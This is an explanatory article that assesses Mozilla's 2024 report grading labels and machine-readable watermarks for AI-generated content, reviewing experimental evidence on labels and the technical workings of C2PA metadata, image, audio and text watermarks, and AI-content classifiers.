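# Mozilla's 2024 assessment of watermarks and labels for AI-generated content

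## What Mozilla assessed and how it reached its two grades

Disclosure of AI-generated content means telling people, or the software they use, that AI made what they see, hear or read. A social media platform can put a notice under a picture, and a company that runs an image generator can hide a signal in the pixels that only software can detect. Lawmakers in several countries now rely on both, hoping that fakes do less damage when people know they are fake. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, asked whether that hope is justified. They graded notices for people "Low" and signals for machines "Fair".

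The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the report on 26 February 2024. Ramak Molavi Vasse'i, Mozilla's research lead for AI transparency, directed the work and Gabriel Udoh co-wrote it. They thank nine reviewers, and they thank Mozilla's EU advocacy lead for connecting the research with Mozilla's advocacy. Mozilla also tries to influence the laws that the report discusses.

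The report's timing had much to do with elections. By the authors' count, more than 64 countries with nearly half the world's population were due to hold national elections in 2024. (Mozilla (2024) said "more than half" in the report's press release, and Molavi Vasse'i said "more than 70 elections" in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla research reveals AI-generated content labeling falls short* (2024).) Deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people or events, were already in the news. In January, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice had gone out to voters in New Hampshire, and explicit fake images of Taylor Swift had drawn 47 million views on X before X suspended the account that posted them.

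On 2 February 2024, EU negotiators agreed a text of the AI Act that required companies to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The US had an executive order and a Senate labelling bill, and China already required generative AI services to label their output. Most of these rules had no track record to examine in early 2024, so Mozilla's two grades are largely forecasts.

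### The terms and the seven methods

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI generates or heavily alters. NIST, the US standards agency, used the term in the title of its 2024 overview, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh place synthetic content at one end of a scale, which they compare to the processing of food. The scale starts with raw content, such as a photograph straight from the camera. Next is minimal editing, such as a change of contrast or a grammar check with Grammarly. "Ultra-processed" content includes a photograph in which someone has swapped one face for another, or a text that a paraphrasing tool has rewritten. The last stage is content made entirely by AI. The harms in the report concern only the last two stages. Any labelling rule has to distinguish light from heavy editing, but Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh do this only through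 examples and give no definition that a platform could apply to a doubtful case.

A label is a disclosure that people can see or hear; the authors call it "human-facing". A machine-readable mark is one that only software can read. Mozilla's list has three kinds of label:

- Visual labels are icons, tags or words on the content itself, such as the icon that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, requires. A visible logo across a picture belongs here, even if people call it a watermark.
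- Audio labels are spoken notices or sounds, for instance "I am a chatbot" at the start of a phone call.
- Written descriptions and disclaimers accompany the content as captions, bylines or notices that run before a video.

It has four kinds of machine-readable mark:

- Cryptographic watermarking hides information that nobody can detect, remove or change without a secret key, at least in principle. The authors put SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, under this heading.
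- Frequency watermarking splits an image or a sound into frequency bands and hides the mark in the low ones, which editing disturbs least.
- Statistical watermarking alters patterns in the content by amounts too small to notice. In text, a secret key can steer the generator's choice of each next word or word fragment, where the choice would otherwise be random.
- Metadata watermarking stores information in the file alongside the content: who made it, when, with what software and with which edits.

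Strictly speaking, only the first three of these are watermarks, because a watermark is part of the content, while metadata is stored alongside it. When a platform strips the metadata from an upload, any watermark in the pixels remains. C2PA, an industry standard supported by Adobe, Microsoft and Google, uses cryptographically signed metadata to record a file's origin and edits. Mozilla's report describes it as a mixture of cryptographic watermarking and metadata.

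People need software to read marks of this kind. A watermark detector looks for one particular watermark, while a classifier works without a mark and guesses from the content's own features whether AI made it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call both "detection mechanisms".

### The Fitness Check

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call their method a Fitness Check, a term borrowed from the European Commission, which uses it for a more formal process. According to the Commission's *Why the Commission evaluates*, a fitness check assesses several related laws or programmes together to find how they help or obstruct each other. Anyone may comment, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives its opinion on the quality of major fitness checks. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe no public consultation, and they ask a simpler question, whether the measure would do what regulators want from it. They draw on the legal scholar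 Helen Xanthaki, who considers a law good if it can help produce the regulatory results its makers wanted.

The check starts from the harms of undisclosed synthetic content. The authors list seven kinds:

- loss of trust in media
- harassment, including sexual deepfakes and child abuse material
- identity theft and other security breaches
- interference in elections
- emotional manipulation
- the decay of AI models that train on other models' output
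- the falling value of human creative work

Most come with real examples. In Spain in September 2023, over 20 girls, the youngest aged eleven, received AI-generated explicit pictures of themselves. In Zambia, a 55-second fake video appeared to show the president, Hakainde Hichilema, announcing that he would not stand again in 2026.

This list covers more than the harms of non-disclosure. The novelists who sued OpenAI object to its use of their books in training, which a label on ChatGPT's output would not address. An explicit fake humiliates the girl in it even when it is labeled, as the authors acknowledge. If a disclosure measure is graded on how well it addresses harms like these, its grade will be lower for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone discloses.

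The authors next name the measure, which they call an "intervention", a term they borrow. Their example is a legal mandate for watermarking or labelling. The grades, however, appear under the headings "Human-Facing Disclosure Methods" and "Machine-Readable Disclosure Methods". The text under these headings mixes mandates with methods, so it is unclear which of the two a "Low" applies to. The distinction matters because a mandate can fail for lack of enforcement even when the method works well.

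The criteria come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose development committee set out five of them in 1991 for judging aid projects. The OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) revised those five and added a sixth, coherence.

| Criterion | What it asks | Its place in Mozilla's Fitness Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the measure address the right needs? | No heading |
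| Coherence | Does it fit with other measures? | No heading |
| Effectiveness | Does it achieve its objectives? | A heading for labels and for machine-readable marks |
| Efficiency | Does it deliver results economically and on time? | No heading; the cost of enforcement comes up for labels |
| Impact | What wider effects does it have, intended or not? | No heading; public distrust and social division come up for labels |
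| Sustainability | Will the benefits last? | A heading for labels only |

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh say that they focused on "the effectiveness of the intervention and, potentially, its sustainability". The OECD allows this narrower focus, since it does not require evaluators to use all six of its criteria and warns against applying them mechanically. Its definition of effectiveness also covers results that an intervention "is expected to achieve", so an assessment of effectiveness can include forecasts.

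The uneven treatment in the last column is harder to defend. For labels, the report discusses effectiveness, sustainability, and the new problems that labels might create. For machine-readable marks, it discusses effectiveness, the danger of relying on technology alone, and the advantage of combining measures, but not whether watermarks will last. Yet the constant change in technology that counts against labels ought to threaten watermarks at least as much, since the people who try to remove them get better tools every year. Distrust and social division, which also count against labels, are closer to what the OECD calls impact, meaning higher-order effects, than to effectiveness, which covers more closely attributable results. The report therefore judged labels on more criteria than it used for watermarks, which may explain some of the difference between the two grades.

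For evidence, the authors did desk research. They read papers, reports and legislation, compared the methods and drew inferences. Then they graded.

### The two grades

Mozilla rated the fitness of labels as LOW because people can tamper with them or leave them off, technology keeps changing, and labels do nothing about wider effects on society. It rated machine-readable marks FAIR for "overall fitness to mitigate the detected harms" because they resist tampering better but achieve little where nobody has reliable software to read them. Mozilla says none of the methods is a "silver bullet" and recommends giving priority to machine-readable marks, together with good detection, education and regulation.

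The two grades are less authoritative than they look, and the authors are fairly open about this. They call the Fitness Check "a purely subjective tool" and offer it as an invitation to think critically about the quality of regulation. They ran no experiment, surveyed nobody and did not test any watermark against an attack. They list scarce data, a fast-moving field and thin earlier research in some areas among the limits of the work. They also note that there is not much research on audio labels, one of the seven methods, but the grade for labels covers audio labels anyway.

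The passages that give the grades cite only four outside sources. The grade for labels cites an article in a public-health journal, for a comparison with health symbols on food packaging, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data used to develop AI would soon be artificial. Neither is evidence about how people respond to AI labels. The grade for machine-readable marks cites a paper on audio watermarking and a social media post by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Earlier chapters draw on some research, including a five-country study of how people understand the wording of labels, but the authors do not show how any of it affected either grade.

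The assessment also has no scoring rule. It does not define "Low" or "Fair", list the other possible grades, set a threshold between grades or weight the criteria. Two careful readers with the same evidence could disagree about either grade, and the method provides no way to settle the disagreement. Mozilla seems aware of this gap in the wider field, since it recommends developing "meaningful success metrics" for regulation.

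Mozilla also warns that the check is "not a judgment on the quality of the methods themselves". A watermark might survive every edit and still do nothing against fraud if the victim's phone never looks for it. Yet Mozilla relies on technical quality for both grades: it marks labels down because they are easy to remove, and marks machine-readable methods up for their "relative security against tampering". Readers can check each of these reasons against experiments, which they can't do with a grade like "Fair", so the reasons are more useful than the grades.

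Grouping all the methods into two classes also loses some information. In their tables of pros and cons, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe cryptographic watermarks as extremely difficult to remove and metadata as lacking tamper resistance, but both fall under the same "Fair" grade. A regulator choosing between them will learn more from the tables.

### What Mozilla and the press made of it

The report gives two grades, one for three kinds of label together and one for four kinds of machine-readable mark, so it doesn't show whether a visual label is more suitable than a caption. Mozilla's press release said the researchers had evaluated seven methods, "none of which received a 'Good' appraisal", which is narrowly true but suggests seven separate results. The release also applied the verdict to "detection and disclosure". Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh discuss detection software and call much of it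 unreliable, but they did not grade it.

Some of the coverage was less accurate. Mozilla ran no tests, but the Washington Examiner reported in *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds* that it had assessed seven tools "through a series of tests and academic reviews". Labels and watermarks also can't identify AI content the way a classifier does, because they work only if somebody attached them beforehand. Techzine reported in *Fake news stays due to challenges in flagging AI content* that AI-made images and text rarely carry any disclosure, but Mozilla never measured how often companies label their output. WorkLife's *Watermarking AI content doesn't go far enough, researchers warn* (2024) was more careful and called the work an analysis. SiliconANGLE correctly described two broad approaches with a grade for each, but both it and the Washington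 Examiner gave the grade for labels as "poor" instead of the published "Low". The Washington Examiner attributed the word "poor" to Molavi Vasse'i, and it may have come from an interview or an earlier draft.

The web and PDF versions of the report differ. On the web page, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's table of pros and cons for written descriptions repeats all nine entries from the table for audio labels word for word, including the remark that "audio labels are easily accessible" at the start of the content. The PDF has the correct table. In it, they say that written descriptions have room for detail about a work's origin or copyright, but that they can overwhelm readers, are hard to read in small type, and may be misunderstood in another context. The PDF is therefore the better source for Mozilla's view of captions and disclaimers.

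## Labels that people see or hear

People can read a label without any software. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh add that labels are cheap, that platforms can standardise them, and that people understand a familiar icon at once, such as the eye that signals surveillance. Honest creators can comply with little effort, and a spoken notice suits a chatbot that sounds human. The authors graded labels "Low" but still consider them a good fit for social media.

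### Mozilla's objections

Their case for the low grade amounts to a set of questions that anyone can ask about a label:

- Will people who mean to deceive apply it? The authors expect them to leave it off, whatever the law requires.
- Can someone cut it off? A caption stays behind when a user downloads the video, and simple editing software removes an icon. Donald Trump's son reposted a fake picture of his father in front of a large crowd without the original note that disclosed it as synthetic.
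- Is it true? Anybody can put an AI label on a real photograph, just as anybody can put a Creative Commons licence on somebody else's work.
- Will people notice and understand it? A viewer who stops early misses a notice at the end, and a reader may take "AI-generated" to mean "untrustworthy".
- Does it help once the harm is done? For the victim of a sexual deepfake, a label comes too late.
- Does it breed distrust? The authors fear that labels will make people more cynical about the media in general.

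Most platforms leave much of the labelling to whoever uploads the content, and fraudsters have no reason to label their fakes. Survey experiments can't test whether they would, because the researchers attach the labels themselves. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 people from the US and the EU, who considered self-disclosure the least reliable of the three labelling mechanisms they discussed. Labelling can also go wrong when no one intends to deceive. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

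Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh argue that people misread labels, citing a study by Epstein and colleagues in the US, China, Mexico, Brazil and India. Participants associated the words "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note in their summary of the study that participants correctly connected the term "AI generated" with AI-made content. A platform can therefore use "AI generated" to tell people where an image came from, but it needs different wording to warn them that the image is deceptive.

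### Do people notice?

Researchers often make labels harder to miss than platforms do. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. They caution that real labels may work less well because people overlook them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under the image, which is closer to real practice. Some participants said they missed it at first glance, even though they were shown only one post.

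People also forget what they saw, or don't believe it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, which was labelled for only some readers. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling the picture's source. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one group saw only correct labels, yet 67.3% of them said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have prompted this answer.

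Most people believe a disclosure that is impossible to miss. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some participants outright that an AI model had written the text they were reading, and 94.6% of them believed it.

### Do people believe the content less?

Labels on misleading AI-generated images modestly reduce belief in the claims of the posts that contain them. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A shift of that size would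 move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 SD. In the second experiment, a label that both disclosed the use of AI and said the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect for the plain AI label among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. The label reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 SD, and a label headed "Misleading" reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. But the small print under "Misleading" also disclosed the use of AI, so the two messages can't be cleanly compared.

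Both of these studies labelled only AI images, and Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading ones, so they can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones or just make them doubt whatever has a label. To separate the two possibilities, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 posts each, in equal numbers of four kinds: true claims with human-made images, false claims with human-made images, and the same two with AI images. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants judged it correctly 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false, with an average score of 0.41, against 0.47 for people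 who saw no labels, on a scale where zero means that someone can't tell the difference at all. The gap between the two groups is tiny and only just statistically significant.

People in the experiment took the label "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false. How often this shortcut misleads people depends on what they usually see. Half of the AI images in the experiment came with true claims, but the researchers had to rewrite captions to reach that share because they could not find enough real examples. The shortcut would be right more often on a platform where most realistic AI news pictures accompany falsehoods. It would become less reliable as more honest publishers used AI illustrations.

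Other work supports the finding that labels hurt true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. The Debrief reported an experiment with over 400 people in which AI labels reduced trust in correct science posts and made false ones more credible. The result for false posts conflicts with the much larger image studies, and I would want to see it replicated before giving it much weight.

 

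AI labels affect written arguments differently from images. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and it had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. A likely reason is that an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it. The word "expert" in the label may also have made the AI seem more authoritative.

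Studies of labels on text have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and others in which the label made little difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

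### Fakes that still persuade

People can also be influenced by a video they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. In the second experiment, some participants saw a deepfake and others a real recording of an actor, after different warnings. The table gives the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

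| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General: deepfake videos exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group, so the specific warning removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the rest. In the first experiment, 53.8% of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The result was similar in the third experiment, which used British participants and a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. A specific warning cut the share who believed the confession from 87.5% to 56.0%.

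The groups in the table had only 34 to 40 members each. A more serious problem is that Carter does not exist, so participants had no facts outside the story. People can know that a film is fiction and still call its villain guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. Spearing and colleagues, who include both of them, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again reduced the deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt without removing it, but the politician was also fictional.

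A false label can also lead people to discount genuine evidence, which would help a politician caught on camera. When the researchers called a genuine confession a deepfake, the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8% (right-hand column of the table).

None of these experiments involved sexual deepfakes. The nearest evidence is about politicians' reputations. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks did not fully undo the damage.

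### Do people act differently?

The plain AI label has little effect on what people say they would share. In two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, it changed stated willingness to share by −0.04 and −0.07 SD, neither distinguishable from zero. Labels that called the content "manipulated" or "false" reduced willingness to share in the first experiment. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect of AI labels on sharing. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, however, labels made people less willing to share posts, including true ones. That study's sample of 11,044 can reveal effects too small for the other studies to detect, so the results may not conflict.

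Whether a small effect on sharing counts as a failure depends on the label's purpose. A platform that labels everything, including holiday pictures and satire, may want people to know how an image was made and to keep sharing it. To stop a fake from spreading, a platform needs to use stronger wording, remove the post, or show it to fewer people.

Adena and colleagues measured a different behaviour, demand for a news outlet's newsletter. On average, AI images and labels changed demand little. But demand was about ten percentage points lower among readers who thought the picture was AI-made, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so some of this gap may come from readers who already distrusted the outlet and were quicker to suspect its pictures.

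### What a missing label tells a reader

Labels also affect what people can infer about unlabelled content. Suppose that a platform shows 1,000 images, that AI made 300 of them, and that 100 of those 300 have a label. AI made 200 of the 900 unlabelled images, or 22%, compared with 30% of all the images, so a missing label is only weak evidence that an image is real. If 290 of the 300 had labels, the share would fall to 10 in 710, or 1.4%, and a missing label would be strong evidence that an image is real.

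The numbers look worse for deceptive images. Suppose the makers of 50 of the 300 AI images want to fool people and leave all 50 unlabelled. Those fakes are 5% of all the images but 5.6% of the unlabelled ones. A reader who is less wary of an image because it has no label is then slightly more likely to be looking at a deceptive fake than before labelling began.

People trust unlabelled images slightly more when some AI images are labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each participant twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and in two of the three groups they labelled three of the six. People in those groups rated the unlabelled images 0.057 SD more authentic, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. Most of the increase seems to have come from the authentic photographs, and the increase for unlabelled AI images was small enough to be chance. Some extra trust was also justified,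 because six of the nine unlabelled posts were authentic, compared with six of all twelve. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* likewise found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed false claims more when the claims came with human-made images. Those images had no label because they weren't AI-generated. A real photograph with a false caption is an old and common form of misinformation, and even a perfect system of AI labels would never flag it.

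Mozilla feared the opposite effect, that labels would spread distrust. Some evidence supports this, but it comes mainly from studies of vague warnings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt even when the recording was real. The researchers advise against using such reminders at all.

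### How the "Low" grade holds up

Mozilla's "Low" rating is reasonable for labels as a defence against deliberate deception. The deceiver decides whether to apply the label, and a fake still has some influence on viewers who see a prominent warning and believe it. The experiments also show that labels can make people too trusting of unlabelled content, an objection Mozilla did not raise.

Mozilla's grade is too harsh as a judgement of how well labels inform people. People in several countries understand the term "AI-generated", and labelling misleading images with it makes them less believable. Participants in the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues rated it 0.65 SD higher than "Misleading" for helping them understand how the content was made. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not.

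Several of Mozilla's claims remain untested. These experiments covered images, video and text, but they did not test spoken labels or measure whether labels divide society. Participants saw labels during a single short survey, while users of a real platform would see them every day for years. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels lost some of their effect with repetition.

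## Watermarks and metadata that machines read

A label usually depends on the person who posts the content. But a company that runs an image generator can put a machine-readable mark in every picture before the user sees it, so even fraudsters get marked files. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh therefore want the companies that generate content to be mainly responsible for marking it.

Mozilla's 2024 assessment rates machine-readable watermarks and metadata "Fair". Mozilla expects their resistance to tampering to help against identity theft and similar fraud. They can also keep AI output from slipping unnoticed into the training data of new models. Mozilla's main reservation is that reliable detection software was often missing in early 2024.

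Better evidence has appeared since Mozilla's 2024 assessment. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reported on several months of work at Microsoft on images, audio and video. In May 2026, the European Commission published *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, in which outside experts reviewed marks for text, for audio, and for images and video. This work supports the outline of Mozilla's argument but contradicts several of its technical claims.

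### Signed metadata

Software that follows the C2PA standard attaches a record of origin and edits to each file it makes. It also computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image at all. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer issued this record for exactly this image. Signed metadata is very hard to forge because a valid signature requires the private key.

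Metadata is very easy to lose. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, notes that cropping, compressing or converting a file can break the signature, and that a screenshot is a new file with no metadata. Many platforms strip metadata from uploads to protect privacy or save space. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture it describes.

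A valid signature doesn't make the record true either, because C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify what the signer wrote. Fritz also criticises the standard for letting software accept signatures from expired or even revoked certificates. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, accept that everything depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. They add that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records unless it has secure hardware.

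Metadata without a signature is weaker still. A generator can write "AI-generated" into a standard field of the file, but anyone can delete those words, or add them to a real photograph to discredit it. Fritz assesses plain metadata, signed metadata and watermarks separately, while Mozilla gave them all the same "Fair". By the reasoning Mozilla applied to labels, plain metadata deserved a "Low", because dishonest people remove the metadata that honest people add, and ordinary handling of the file also loses it.

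Mozilla also describes C2PA as a way to insert a watermark into content, but the C2PA signature protects metadata and doesn't change the pixels. A company can add a separate watermark that contains an identification number. If the image loses its metadata, software can read the number and look up the original record. Young and colleagues consider this pairing a promising way to produce results the public can rely on. Mozilla may have had something similar in mind, but a regulator who took its description literally would expect C2PA data to survive a screenshot.

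### Watermarks in pixels and sound

A typical watermarking system has an embedder, a secret key and a detector. The embedder makes changes across the image or recording that are too small to see or hear, and the detector uses the key to test for their pattern. A crude embedder overwrites the least significant digit of each pixel's colour value, but mild compression or resizing destroys this watermark. Newer systems train two neural networks together, one to hide the signal and the other to find it. During training, software distorts the content between these two steps, so the networks learn patterns that survive compression, cropping and colour changes.

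Fritz puts SynthID among these learned systems, while Mozilla calls it cryptographic. When Fritz finished the study in October 2025, Google had published too little about SynthID for images and video to assess it properly. That month, DeepMind researchers reported results for a variant meant for partner companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the variant's detector found 99.72% of marked images even after the worst distortions in the test, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37% of marked images. Google ran the test itself, and the figures may not apply to the version in its own products.

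Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% matters on a large platform. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that processes a billion audio clips a day. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, staff would have to review about a million clips daily.

Mozilla claims that current watermarking schemes "are not designed for detection". San Roman and colleagues make a similar criticism, but only of older audio watermarks, which were mostly used to protect copyright. The designers of those watermarks assumed that every recording being checked had a mark, so they trained the software to read the hidden message using only marked recordings. As a result, the software is poor at telling whether a recording has a mark.

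San Roman and colleagues then built AudioSeal to solve this problem. One neural network adds a faint signal underneath louder sounds of similar pitch, so that people don't notice it. During training, software replaces random stretches of the marked recording with silence or unmarked sound, and a second network learns to detect which stretches still have the mark. It labels every sixteen-thousandth of a second as marked or unmarked, so it can find a few seconds of cloned speech inside a long genuine recording. In their tests, it detected marks almost perfectly after a wide range of ordinary edits.

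Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh mention AudioSeal earlier in their report and quote Meta's description of it as designed for detection. Their general claim was therefore wrong when they published it. The claim was more accurate for video. Fritz finds that developers made most video watermarks for copyright purposes and did not test whether they suit AI transparency.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Suppose a secret key divides all words into two halves, and a generator favours one half when several words would fit. People who don't know the key use favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word text by a person will contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1). A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in about one in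 90,000 texts.

The same 65% rate is weak evidence in a short text. The table uses the bell-curve approximation, and its last column assumes that the detector flags a text only when the count is at least four standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

| Length in words | Favoured words by chance | Favoured words at 65% | Unmarked texts that reach 65% by luck | Marked texts that the detector misses |
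|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25, give or take 3.5 | 32 or 33 | 1 in 60 | 98% |
| 200 | 100, give or take 7 | 130 | 1 in 90,000 | 40% |
| 400 | 200, give or take 10 | 260 | 1 in a billion | 2% |

A teacher who treated 65% as proof and checked sixty 50-word answers, all written by pupils without AI, could expect to accuse one pupil wrongly. With the stricter rule, the teacher would wrongly accuse almost nobody but miss nearly every watermarked answer. Only longer texts reduce both errors. Discussion of the EU's code of practice has included a threshold of 200 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model picks one at a time. These error rates show why a threshold might fall near there, although a different watermarking scheme would give different numbers.

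*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) illustrates this type of watermark with two AI-written passages about a species of turtle. The marked passage had 72 favoured tokens out of 100, and the unmarked one had 51 out of 91. Real versions of the scheme use the key and the previous few tokens to choose a new favoured half at every step, so no word is always favoured. They also make the other half less likely without banning it, because a ban would sometimes block necessary words such as "the" and soon make the text nonsensical.

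Anthropic uses a different method for its Claude models. The company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would fit, a model normally uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's method instead uses the secret key and the preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, and the company says the model does not favor any particular word as a result. Someone with the key can check whether the choices match those the key would have produced. In Puccetti's example of SynthID-Text, the model draws eight candidate tokens, and three secret lists each eliminate half of the remaining candidates until one is left.

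Longer text also makes Claude's watermark easier to detect, because each point where the model can choose between suitable words adds a little evidence. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark has nothing to act on. Computer code and factual prose offer fewer choices than an essay of the same length. Puccetti cites a scheme that worked with as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced up to half of them, but its performance also depended heavily on how predictable the text was.

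A detected watermark does not prove that Claude wrote the text. A translation by Claude carries the full mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word in it. Proofreading is less clear, and the result may depend on how much Claude changed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that proofread text can carry a mark, but Anthropic also says that a handful of corrections may be too few to register. Anyone who wants to use a positive result against a student or an author would need other evidence of who did the writing.

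A watermark in the words themselves remains after copying and pasting. Mozilla says copying and pasting easily removes cryptographic watermarks from text, but its explanation concerns marks in formatting or metadata. Light editing will probably leave some of Claude's watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem for every kind of watermark. Researchers have both removed and forged watermarks, and Puccetti finds that the text watermarks that best survive editing are the easiest to forge. Mozilla was right that watermarks resist tampering better than captions, but it was too confident in calling cryptographic watermarks "extremely difficult to remove or forge."

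### Classifiers against watermark detectors

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh say that machine-readable marks need robust detection, and then discuss classifiers, which don't read marks. In text, a classifier may pick up on habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly", an example given by Anthropic. A watermark detector needs the right key and doesn't rely on style.

Mozilla's main example of unreliable detection is a classifier that OpenAI launched in January 2023 and withdrew within months. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. Suppose an editor runs it on 1,000 texts, 200 of them written by AI. At those rates, it correctly flags 52 of the 200 and wrongly flags 72 of the other 800. More than half of the flagged texts were written by people, and the classifier misses 148 AI texts.

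A watermark detector would make different mistakes with the same texts. If half of the AI texts had a watermark it could read and were all long enough, it could find nearly all 100 of them and wrongly flag almost no human writing. It could not find the other 100. The failure of OpenAI's classifier is therefore not evidence against watermarks. The study Mozilla cites, in which detection tools were more likely to flag non-native English speakers, is not evidence against them either, because a test for a secret key does not depend on how fluently someone writes.

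Classifiers are still useful because they are the only one of these tools that works on unmarked content. Fritz expects regulators to need them when somebody has removed a mark or never added one. But a classifier may fail when the generator changes. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise speech from Meta's Voicebox generator. Both perfectly separated Voicebox speech from natural speech, but the classifier did much worse on a harder version of the task that involved re-synthesised speech.

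### Who can check a mark

Mozilla's main reservation about machine-readable marks was the lack of good detectors, and detection is the area that has changed most since. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a standalone platform for recognising content from Google's AI or its partners' tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners and says Apple will follow.

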